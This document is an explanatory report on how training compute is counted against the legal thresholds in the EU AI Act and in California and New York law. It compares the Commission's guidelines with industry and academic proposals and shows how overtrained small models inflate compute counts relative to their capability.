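# Training compute that adds little capability but counts toward regulatory thresholds

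## What a training-compute count measures and when it misleads

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Laws in the European Union and some US states attach extra duties to models whose training compute passes a fixed number, because more training has generally produced more capable models. But a developer can use many operations on work that improves a model only slightly. Where the law counts those operations, a fairly weak model can fall under rules meant for the strongest ones.

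Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and a thousand would need roughly a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the best-known of the legal thresholds.

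### The stages of training

A language model is mainly a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine what text it produces for a given input. Training adjusts these parameters. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model text from the web, books and computer code, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm compares these with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters a little to make that token more likely next time. The average remaining error is called the loss, and most research on the effects of compute uses it to measure progress.

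After pre-training, the model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Many also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the algorithm makes the well-rated behaviour more likely. The ratings can come from human preferences, for example, or from a test of whether a program runs.

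These later stages, together called post-training, used to take little compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Developers have since moved much more compute into reinforcement learning, so the 1% is a poor guide to current leading models. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. An operation in post-training can therefore add much more capability than one in pre-training, but a count in FLOP gives both the same weight.

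### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers estimate the total number of training operations from the model's design or from hardware use, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a formula for each approach. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission, the EU's executive, uses them as the basis for enforcing the rules on these models. The guidelines let a provider use any method that is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%.

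The formula based on the model's design is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all of their parameters for every token. D includes repeats. For example, the Commission's annex enters about 10 trillion tokens for a model that went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times.

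Model A, an unnamed language model in the annex, has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed and U their utilisation, the share of peak speed that they reach. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so U is well below 100%. Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 720 million chip-seconds. The European Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, which gives about 10^23 FLOP, or 1.08 × 10^23 before rounding. That is just above the lower of the two EU thresholds. At a utilisation of 45%, Model B would have been just below it.

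Another entry in the annex suggests that the two methods can give very different totals. Model H has one billion parameters, and the hardware formula gives it 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The design formula would give that total only if the developer had used about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest figure the annex gives for any other model. The chips may have run far below 50% of peak speed, or the recorded hours may have included work other than updating this model's parameters, but a reader can't tell which from the final count alone.

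### Why laws use compute, and where they draw the line

Legislators care about risk, but no one can measure a model's risk before the model exists. A compute figure is available much earlier. Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk through a chain of correlations. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, both because people can misuse the model for worse things and because more people come to rely on it. None of these correlations is tight, and they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

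Their reasons for using it anyway are mostly practical. Developers have to plan and pay for large training runs in advance, so they can estimate the compute before training starts. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. The threshold is also hard to dodge, because with the same methods, less compute generally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can often adjust a benchmark score without changing much else. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so the threshold keeps small companies and universities out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, assuming what they call an optimistic price and excluding staff and any work beyond pre-training. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost at tens of millions of euros.

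Another reason the Commission gives for using compute is that it combines model size and the amount of training data into one number, so the law needs one threshold instead of two. But that number doesn't show how the developer divided the compute between size and data, which affects how good the model is. Model C in the annex has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as Model A. Its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as Model A saw, which brings its training compute to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Model C is therefore above the 10^23 threshold, while the much larger Model A is below it.

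Three training-compute thresholds matter here. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as a "general-purpose AI model" in the EU. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act apply above 10^26 operations, and require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state.

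Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the EU duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations, ordering corrective steps and issuing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Equivalent compute, inflation and over-inclusion

A compute-optimal model is a natural baseline for judging whether a compute count overstates a model's capability. Its developer chose the split between model size and training data that gives the lowest loss for the compute available. A model's **equivalent compute** is the least compute with which a compute-optimal model would reach the same loss or capability. The **inflation factor** is the counted compute divided by the equivalent compute. **Over-inclusion** occurs when a rule covers a model that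 lacks the capability the threshold is meant to indicate.

Suppose a company trains a small model for a very long time, using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, when a compute-optimal model could have reached the same loss with 4 × 10^24. The inflation factor is 3. The AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk because its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, although the equivalent compute is less than half of that threshold. If the company instead spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the same inflation factor, the equivalent compute is 2 × 10^25, and the model exceeds the threshold by either measure.

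In general, for a threshold T and an inflation factor f, the count misclassifies a model only if

T < C < f × T

If a training-compute count is inflated by a factor of 3 and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the rule wrongly captures models with counts between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Models below this band are not captured, and models above it would be captured even after the count was corrected. Estimating how many models a law wrongly captures therefore requires knowing how many fall inside the band, as well as the inflation factor.

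As training methods improve, a given capability requires less compute. Nearly every current model would seem to have used more compute than its capability required if compared with a model trained using next year's methods. The comparison is fair only if both models use data and techniques of the same quality.

The AI Act aims at "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not read that as a fixed level. As the leading models improve, a model just above 10^25 FLOP can fall out of the most advanced group even if its developer wasted no compute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite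 calls from experts and EU governments. An outdated threshold and an inflated compute count can both cause models that are not at the frontier to be covered. Raising the threshold addresses the first problem but not the second, because an inflated count can still put a less capable model just above the new threshold.

### Spent, counted, useful

People who complain about wasted compute often treat three separate questions as one: whether the developer used the compute, whether the rule counts it, and whether it made the model more capable.

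A training-compute count is also an imperfect measure of spending. Idle chips add to the cost of a training run but not to its FLOP count, which is why the hardware formula includes utilisation. An expensive run may therefore fall below a regulatory threshold.

The rules exempt much real computation from the count. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities can take a good deal of compute, but the European Commission tells providers to leave such evaluations out, so they cannot push a model over a threshold. Compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has produced, can count even when some of the data is discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best 10 and does not publish them, the wider count that applies at 10^25 includes the operations used to generate all 100. The Commission correctly reasons that the developer needed all 100 to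 find the best 10, but the count does not show how much the model improved from generating ten times as many samples as it kept.

A compute count can also understate a model's capability. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model may gain a lot from the larger one's training, but the Commission's guidelines leave that training out of the smaller model's count, so a capable model can stay below a threshold.

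### A threshold as a first filter

Compute thresholds are designed to include some models that may not need further safeguards. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold should serve as an "initial filter", an inexpensive test that identifies the models worth a closer look and exempts the rest. Better measures, such as tests of what a model can do, should then be used to decide which safeguards it needs. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, although the number of users doesn't determine how harmful a platform is. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency begins a full ecological assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant has crossed a set level.

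A compute threshold used as a filter will misclassify some models wherever it is set. Heim and Koessler accept that a low threshold may catch too many models and a high one too few, and they see no obviously correct number because it is so uncertain which models are dangerous. They argue that critics of compute as a measure, including the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, judge it as a final verdict on risk, which it was never meant to be.

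This defence is persuasive as long as a false alarm has minor consequences. Heim and Koessler argue that a cruder measure should trigger lighter duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Notifying a regulator takes a company little effort, but the EU's 10^25 threshold also triggers duties to evaluate the model, mitigate risks and maintain cybersecurity. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

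## What regulators tell developers to count

To compare a model with a threshold, developers must first decide which computation to count. Pre-training clearly counts, but it is less clear whether to include the compute used to produce training data, run failed experiments, or train another model that this one learned from. The European Commission has published fairly detailed instructions, while California's law covers this in one sentence. Industry and researchers have proposed three further rules, each based on a different view of the count's purpose.

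### The EU's general rule

The EU's rule comes from three texts with different legal force. Article 51(2) of the AI Act, which is binding, applies the 10^25 threshold to the "cumulative" compute used for training but doesn't define "cumulative". Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, partly defines the term to include activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The annex to the Commission's guidelines turns this into instructions for counting compute. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider that follows the annex knows how the Commission will count but can't be sure that the court would agree.

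Under the annex, providers should as a general rule count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The words "will contribute" matter because providers may have to make the estimate before training ends. The annex has no complete list of what to include because, the European Commission explains, training methods are too varied and change too fast.

The recital and the annex apply slightly different tests, with the recital looking at the purpose of the compute and the annex at its effect. Suppose a developer generates a batch of training data as an experiment, finds it useless and deletes all of it. The purpose was to improve the model, but the model was never trained on the data, so under the annex the developer can leave that compute out.

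Some of the annex's other exemptions also follow from the general rule. Evaluation is exempt, and it doesn't improve the model. Exploratory research may improve the model a great deal, but the Commission doesn't count compute that helps only through what researchers learn. Other exemptions are harder to derive from the rule. Training the larger "teacher" model in distillation clearly contributes to the smaller model's capabilities, and training a reward model, the separate model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning, clearly contributes to those of the model being trained. The Commission exempts both without giving a reason. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data on the practical ground that nobody may be able to tell such data apart from other public data.

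The exemption for reward models covers only the compute used to train them. Under the general rule, a provider should probably count the compute used to score millions of attempts with one. The Commission describes its exemptions as examples and expects the list to change, so a provider with a new technique has to apply the general rule.

### Two definitions of training compute

The guidelines give "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, it is the wider cumulative total, which a provider must also use to determine whether its model belongs in that category.

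Generating synthetic data can push a model over the upper threshold but not over the lower one. A model might take 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, plus 3 × 10^24 to generate training data that the developer keeps private. The narrow count is 8 × 10^24, but the cumulative count is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. A much smaller model might take 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train and 3 × 10^22 for its private synthetic data. The provider compares only the 9 × 10^22 with the lower threshold of 10^23, so the model stays below it.

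The Commission doesn't explain why it uses two definitions, but two reasons seem likely. It wants a test for general-purpose models that small companies can apply easily, and few of them keep full records of how they made their data. It also derived the 10^23 figure from compute estimates for eight existing models. Those estimates mostly cover the training itself, so a narrow count is comparable to them.

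The word "directly" is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts can take far more compute than updating its parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives an extreme example. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. If only the updates counted, the total would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

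Erben and colleagues would count the search. They use almost the same phrase as the Commission, compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", but extend it to training examples that the model produces for itself and that depend on its current state. The annex doesn't specify whether the Commission reads the phrase this way. This hardly matters at the 10^25 threshold, because the general rule is broad enough to include the attempts. At the 10^23 threshold, it could determine whether a small model trained mainly by reinforcement learning counts as general-purpose.

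### The 30% margin and number formats

The Commission allows a 30% margin because providers may struggle to measure cumulative compute precisely, especially before training is complete. Providers must document their method, assumptions and the uncertainty.

The margin is wide enough to matter near a threshold. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of 10^25. A provider must use its best judgement rather than pick the most convenient figure in that range, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that a slightly low estimate was dishonest.

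The margin offers no relief to a model whose count is accurate but inflated, because there is no measurement error to forgive.

Providers must also count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers involved. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits mean a rougher approximation. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore double its count while keeping the same chips busy for the same time.

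Erben and colleagues give a good reason not to discount lower-precision operations, even though counting them in full may look like a penalty for efficiency. With the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit, so a discount would make the count a worse guide to capability.

Erben and colleagues generally advise ignoring numerical precision when counting operations, but they depart from this for BitNet, an experimental design that stores each parameter in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with much simpler steps. They calculate that BitNet uses about 38 times less energy per operation, and suggest that the 6 in the standard formula could fall to 0.16 for such models. This would weight operations by energy, so a run that the ordinary formula puts at 10^25 FLOP would count as about 2.6 × 10^23.

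The EU's wording also poses a problem for low-precision methods that use integer arithmetic, which handles only whole numbers. Article 51(2) mentions only floating-point operations, and the annex doesn't discuss integer operations. California's definition covers both.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission's position changed a good deal between the draft it released for comment in April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), and the final text it published that July.

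The most visible change was to the lower threshold, which rose from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. The draft relied partly on examples of models that universities and research non-profits had trained only for research. The Commission removed these examples because it decided they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Model A is below the final threshold but would have been well above the draft one.

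The final text also changed which compute counts toward the cumulative total. The AI Office had proposed counting work that was part of training or fed directly into it, and excluding anything done before the large pre-training run, such as prototypes, small test runs and the search for good training settings. That cutoff is easy to apply, but it fits badly with synthetic data, which the draft counted even though a developer may well generate it before pre-training starts. Under the final text, compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities, regardless of when the developer used it. This rule is more coherent but requires more judgement.

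The draft accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The final text allows 30%, which is much more realistic. Erben and colleagues compared the two standard estimation methods, one based on hardware and the other on the model's design, on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the true figure lies midway between two such estimates, each is off by 15% to 18%, so a provider could follow the Commission's own formula correctly and still miss a 5% target.

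A smaller change affects "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In the formula 6 × P × D, P stood for the parameters active in each pass in the draft, but it stands for all parameters in the final text, and the Commission recommends the formula only for dense models. Providers of other models have to work out the operations in each pass and multiply by the number of passes. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, putting the full number into the formula would overstate the compute 15-fold.

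The final annex appears to be unchanged since July 2025. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and mentions no amendment. A law firm's note, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives two later dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but reports the same 10^23 criterion and no change to the counting rules. The later dates may come from updates to the web page or from translations, as the page offers the text in all 24 official languages.

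The AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions, which touch on compute thresholds. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has mostly supervised companies through technical discussions and expects to hold more of them now that it can impose fines. Providers will probably settle many doubtful items this way, but because the discussions are private, their competitors won't learn from them how to count those items.

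### The United States

The 10^26 threshold entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report models above that level to the federal government. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that the Commerce Department used the same figure in a 2025 rule on exporting model parameters. That rule has also been withdrawn, leaving only state rules.

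California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't reset the count by treating a heavily retrained model as a new product. This part of the definition becomes more important as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of compute.

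The statute contains no formula, margin of error or list of exclusions. It doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded runs or teacher models, or specify how large a modification must be to count as material. Because the total "includes" the listed items, a developer can't be sure the list is complete. Developers could use the EU's annex to fill the gaps, but California's regulators and courts don't have to accept it.

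SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a main threshold and a second one for further work on a model it already covered, as Casper and colleagues describe. SB 53 instead adds the later work to a single total.

New York has amended its RAISE Act to be closer to California's law, and similar questions are likely to arise in New York. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in California's law every year and recommend changes, which gives the state a chance to settle some of these questions.

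### Counting what ends up in the model

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a narrow count in 2024. Its *Issue Brief* recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". It also leaves out recomputation, in which a chip repeats calculations because storing the results would take too much memory. If a developer combines several models and trains them further as one, it should count the compute used for all of them. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter count as two models, even if users always use them together.

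The Forum wants safety measures to be proportionate to capability, and its approach suits that aim because two equally good models get similar compute totals even if one team needed five attempts and the other needed one. The brief would also limit paperwork by having a developer report only the best variant every six months when several variants of one base model each exceed a threshold.

But the Forum doesn't fully apply the brief's reasoning. If the test is whether information ends up in the final model, synthetic data and a teacher model's outputs should pass, since the final model learns directly from both, but the Forum doesn't discuss either. Casper and colleagues object that the recommendations would let developers leave out large parts of the development process, and point out that the Forum represents the industry's interests. Regulators would also depend heavily on the developer's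 account of which runs it discarded.

### Counting everything a project spends

Casper and colleagues, by contrast, would count all the compute that a developer uses in making a model. This includes training a teacher model, preparing data, and training several candidate models to choose the best. Their main reason is that developers will adapt to any rule, so exempting an activity gives them a motive to move work into it. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the teacher model that had helped to train it.

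Regulators allow two main exemptions. A developer need not count the compute used to make open models or data that it obtained free from others, partly because it often can't find out how much was used. Regulators might still count the compute behind anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it with the count reset to zero.

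The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national-security dangers or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Casper and colleagues agree that the line is hard to draw, but would require developers to give a written justification that an auditor could check. Erben and colleagues have the better case on training, because nobody can cleanly separate its effects on the model. Testing is easier to exempt because it doesn't change the model.

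To keep the wide count manageable, Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates and require an itemised report, much like a company's financial accounts. They would also add a spending threshold. Paying people to write training data uses hardly any compute, while having a model write it uses a lot, so a developer could stay under a single limit by switching from one kind of data to the other, which would be harder with both limits in place.

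Their approach ties the total less closely to the model. A team that makes many mistakes gets a higher count than a competent team with an equally good model. Companies also share research among several models, so someone has to decide how much of the research compute to count toward each. Casper and colleagues concede that some grey areas are inevitable. They don't propose a threshold. Their count would be higher than the EU's for many models, so applying it at 10^25 FLOP would bring in models that the current rule leaves out, even though those models would be no more capable than before.

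### Counting what feeds the parameter updates

Erben and colleagues take a middle position. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Joint Research Centre published their study, but it doesn't represent the Commission's view, and the final guidelines differ from the study in important ways.

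A new training technique therefore counts by default, without any amendment to the rule. The second question is whether the work was done for one model or could be reused for others. An ordinary synthetic dataset can train any number of models, so Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to produce it, just as nobody counts the effort of writing a book. They acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111, which explicitly names synthetic data generation. Adopting this part of their proposal would require changing the recital or reading it in a very strained way.

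They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They chose 20% because it is slightly more than the typical uncertainty in a compute estimate. For example, the developers of Tülu 405B, an open model, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. That step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original training. Auditing so small an amount makes little sense, although the step raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

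However, 20% is a lot near a threshold. If a model uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the minor operations account for 2.3 × 10^24, leaving them out brings the total down to 9.7 × 10^24. A developer might also split one large activity into several small ones. The cap on the combined share limits this, but a developer can still gain by staying just below it.

Finally, the study proposes requiring providers to estimate compute both from the model's design and from hardware use, then take the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product). For estimates of 1 and 1.4, that gives 1.18. The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 1.17. The difference is trivial for estimates this close, but if one estimate is four times the other, the means are 2 and 1.6 times the smaller one, and a regulator would have to choose between them.

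A bigger difficulty is that the two methods may not measure the same thing. According to the paper, hardware records usually capture all computation, whatever its purpose. If a provider's records include work that the rule excludes, averaging the two estimates counts part of that work. Comparing them is still useful, because a regulator can use a large gap to decide where to ask questions.

### One model under different rules

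A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning updates, and 2 × 10^24 to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. It also uses 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data and 3 × 10^24 on experiments that it abandons.

The EU's cumulative count is 1.1 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would leave out the synthetic data, for a total of 9 × 10^24, while Casper and colleagues would count everything, for a total of 1.4 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum's approach gives at least 7 × 10^24, and possibly more depending on how one treats the attempts and the synthetic data. The highest of these figures for the same model is twice the lowest.

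None of these rules excludes pre-training compute that adds little capability. If the developer had used the same 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a much smaller model for much longer, all of it would still count.

In the table, "unclear" means that the text doesn't settle the question.

| Practice | EU, 10^23 threshold | EU, 10^25 threshold | California | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
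|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, however long | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Attempts generated during reinforcement learning | Unclear | Counted | Counted | Unclear | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Excluded | Counted | Unclear | Unclear | Counted | Excluded |
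| Abandoned experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear | Excluded | Counted | Excluded |
| Recomputation to save memory | Unclear | Excluded | Unclear | Excluded | Counted | Unclear |
| Safety evaluations | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear | Unclear | Counted, unless open and free | Excluded |
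| Earlier training of parameters that the model reuses | Unclear | Counted | Unclear | Counted, if trained further together | Counted, unless open and free | Counted in part |

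## Small models trained far past the compute-optimal point

A developer can increase training compute without enlarging the model by training it on more text. Past a certain point, the developer could have reached a lower loss with the same compute by training a larger model on less text. Researchers call training past that point overtraining. Every accounting rule described so far counts these operations in full, because they directly update the parameters of the finished model.

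### A one-off cost and a running cost

The usual reference point for compute-optimal training is a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a developer with more compute should increase model size and training data at the same rate, and that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla at that ratio, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed much larger models.

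Their calculation stops when training ends. In use, each token that a model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a model half the size costs half as much to run. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two costs together:

lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

N is the number of parameters (P in the Commission's formula), D is the number of training tokens, and D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training budget and looked for the lowest loss, whereas Sardana and colleagues fix the loss and look for the N and D that reach it with the least lifetime compute. The developer has to guess D_inf before training starts.

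According to Sardana and colleagues, a developer who plans a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use could cut lifetime compute by 17%, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, by instead training a 7-billion-parameter model on enough extra text to reach the same loss. The smaller model saves 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in use, so the extra training must take about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

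The more tokens a model will process after training, the more lifetime compute a developer can save by training a smaller model on more text. For a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens, switching to 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text cuts lifetime compute by 28%. But training compute rises by 29%, because 13.6/30 × 2.84 is about 1.29. Both models have the same loss, so the smaller one has an inflation factor of 1.29, and the developer who minimises lifetime compute ends up with a higher regulatory count.

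Many developers train small models far past the compute-optimal point. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts its ratio at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio.

### The loss formula

To find out how much of that training a compute-optimal model would have needed, one has to predict loss from size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues used this formula:

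L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Since the terms are added, more data shrinks only the third. As a small model trains on more text, the third term soon becomes tiny, and the second makes up nearly all of the loss above E.

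The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading their positions and colours from a chart, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published numbers worse. The original coefficients implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla at 20. The corrected ones give about 20:

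E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658

### From loss to equivalent compute

The corrected formula gives a model's equivalent compute in four steps.

1. Work out the second and third terms for the model and add them. Call the sum R, the reducible loss. E drops out because it is the same for any model on the same kind of text.
2. Divide R between the two terms as a compute-optimal model would. At the optimum, shifting a little compute from parameters to data must leave the loss unchanged, which happens when α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. The parameter term is then β/(α + β) of R, or 51.3%, and the data term is the other 48.7%.
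3. Solve for size and data: N* = (A / 0.513R)^(1/α) and D* = (B / 0.487R)^(1/β).
4. Equivalent compute is 6 × N* × D*. Dividing the model's counted compute by this gives the inflation factor.

Equivalent compute varies as R to the power of −5.6, so a compute-optimal developer needs about 6% more compute to cut the reducible loss, R, by 1%.

### Model C

The Commission's Model C has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Its parameter term is 0.427 and its data term is 0.023, so R is 0.450. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 3.5 billion parameters and 75 billion training tokens. Training it would take 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the inflation factor is about 81.

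Training Model C on more text would hardly help. With unlimited text, the data term would fall to zero and R to 0.427, which corresponds to an equivalent compute of 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP. According to the formula, no amount of training could bring a model of this size close to the performance of a compute-optimal model trained with 10^23 FLOP.

The comparison with Model A, the larger model that stays below the 10^23 FLOP threshold, is an even bigger problem for a rule based on compute. The formula gives Model A an equivalent compute of 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 14 times that of Model C. If the formula is even roughly right, ranking the two models by training compute puts them in the wrong order.

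The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers usually need about that much to train billion-parameter models on large datasets. By the 6ND formula, a one-billion-parameter model would use that compute on about 17 trillion tokens, so the Commission built its threshold around a heavily overtrained model. A compute-optimal model at 10^23 FLOP would have about 29 billion parameters. The Commission's typical model has an inflation factor of about 27. Model C's equivalent compute is about 60 times below the threshold, but it is a little under half that of the Commission's typical model. Model C is thus only somewhat weaker than the model the Commission had in mind, and its inclusion need not have been accidental.

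The lower threshold is also meant to identify models that can do many different things, which takes much less capability than matching the best models. The guidelines make an exception for a model that passes 10^23 FLOP but can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's examples are mostly specialised models, such as speech transcribers, but a provider could try to claim the exception for a very small chatbot.

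### A model that just reaches 10^25

At the higher EU threshold, the same amount of text inflates training compute much less. With 36 trillion tokens, a model needs about 46.3 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP. Its parameter term is 0.094, its data term is again 0.023, and R is 0.117. The compute-optimal equivalent has about 169 billion parameters, 3 trillion training tokens and 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the inflation factor is 3.3.

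The factor shrinks because the larger model is less overtrained. Its 36 trillion tokens come to about 780 per parameter instead of 60,000. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrite the loss formula in a way that makes this easy to see. They treat α and β as equal, which is nearly true, and express the loss in terms of compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters. It follows from their version that the inflation factor depends only on m, the model's ratio divided by the compute-optimal ratio:

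inflation factor = [(m^η + m^(−η)) / 2]^(1/η)

Here η is half of the shared exponent, or about 0.18. At twice the optimal ratio, the developer uses only about 4% more compute than necessary, and at four times the optimal ratio, about 20% more. The factor reaches 2.7 at 32 times the optimum and 5.5 at 100 times.

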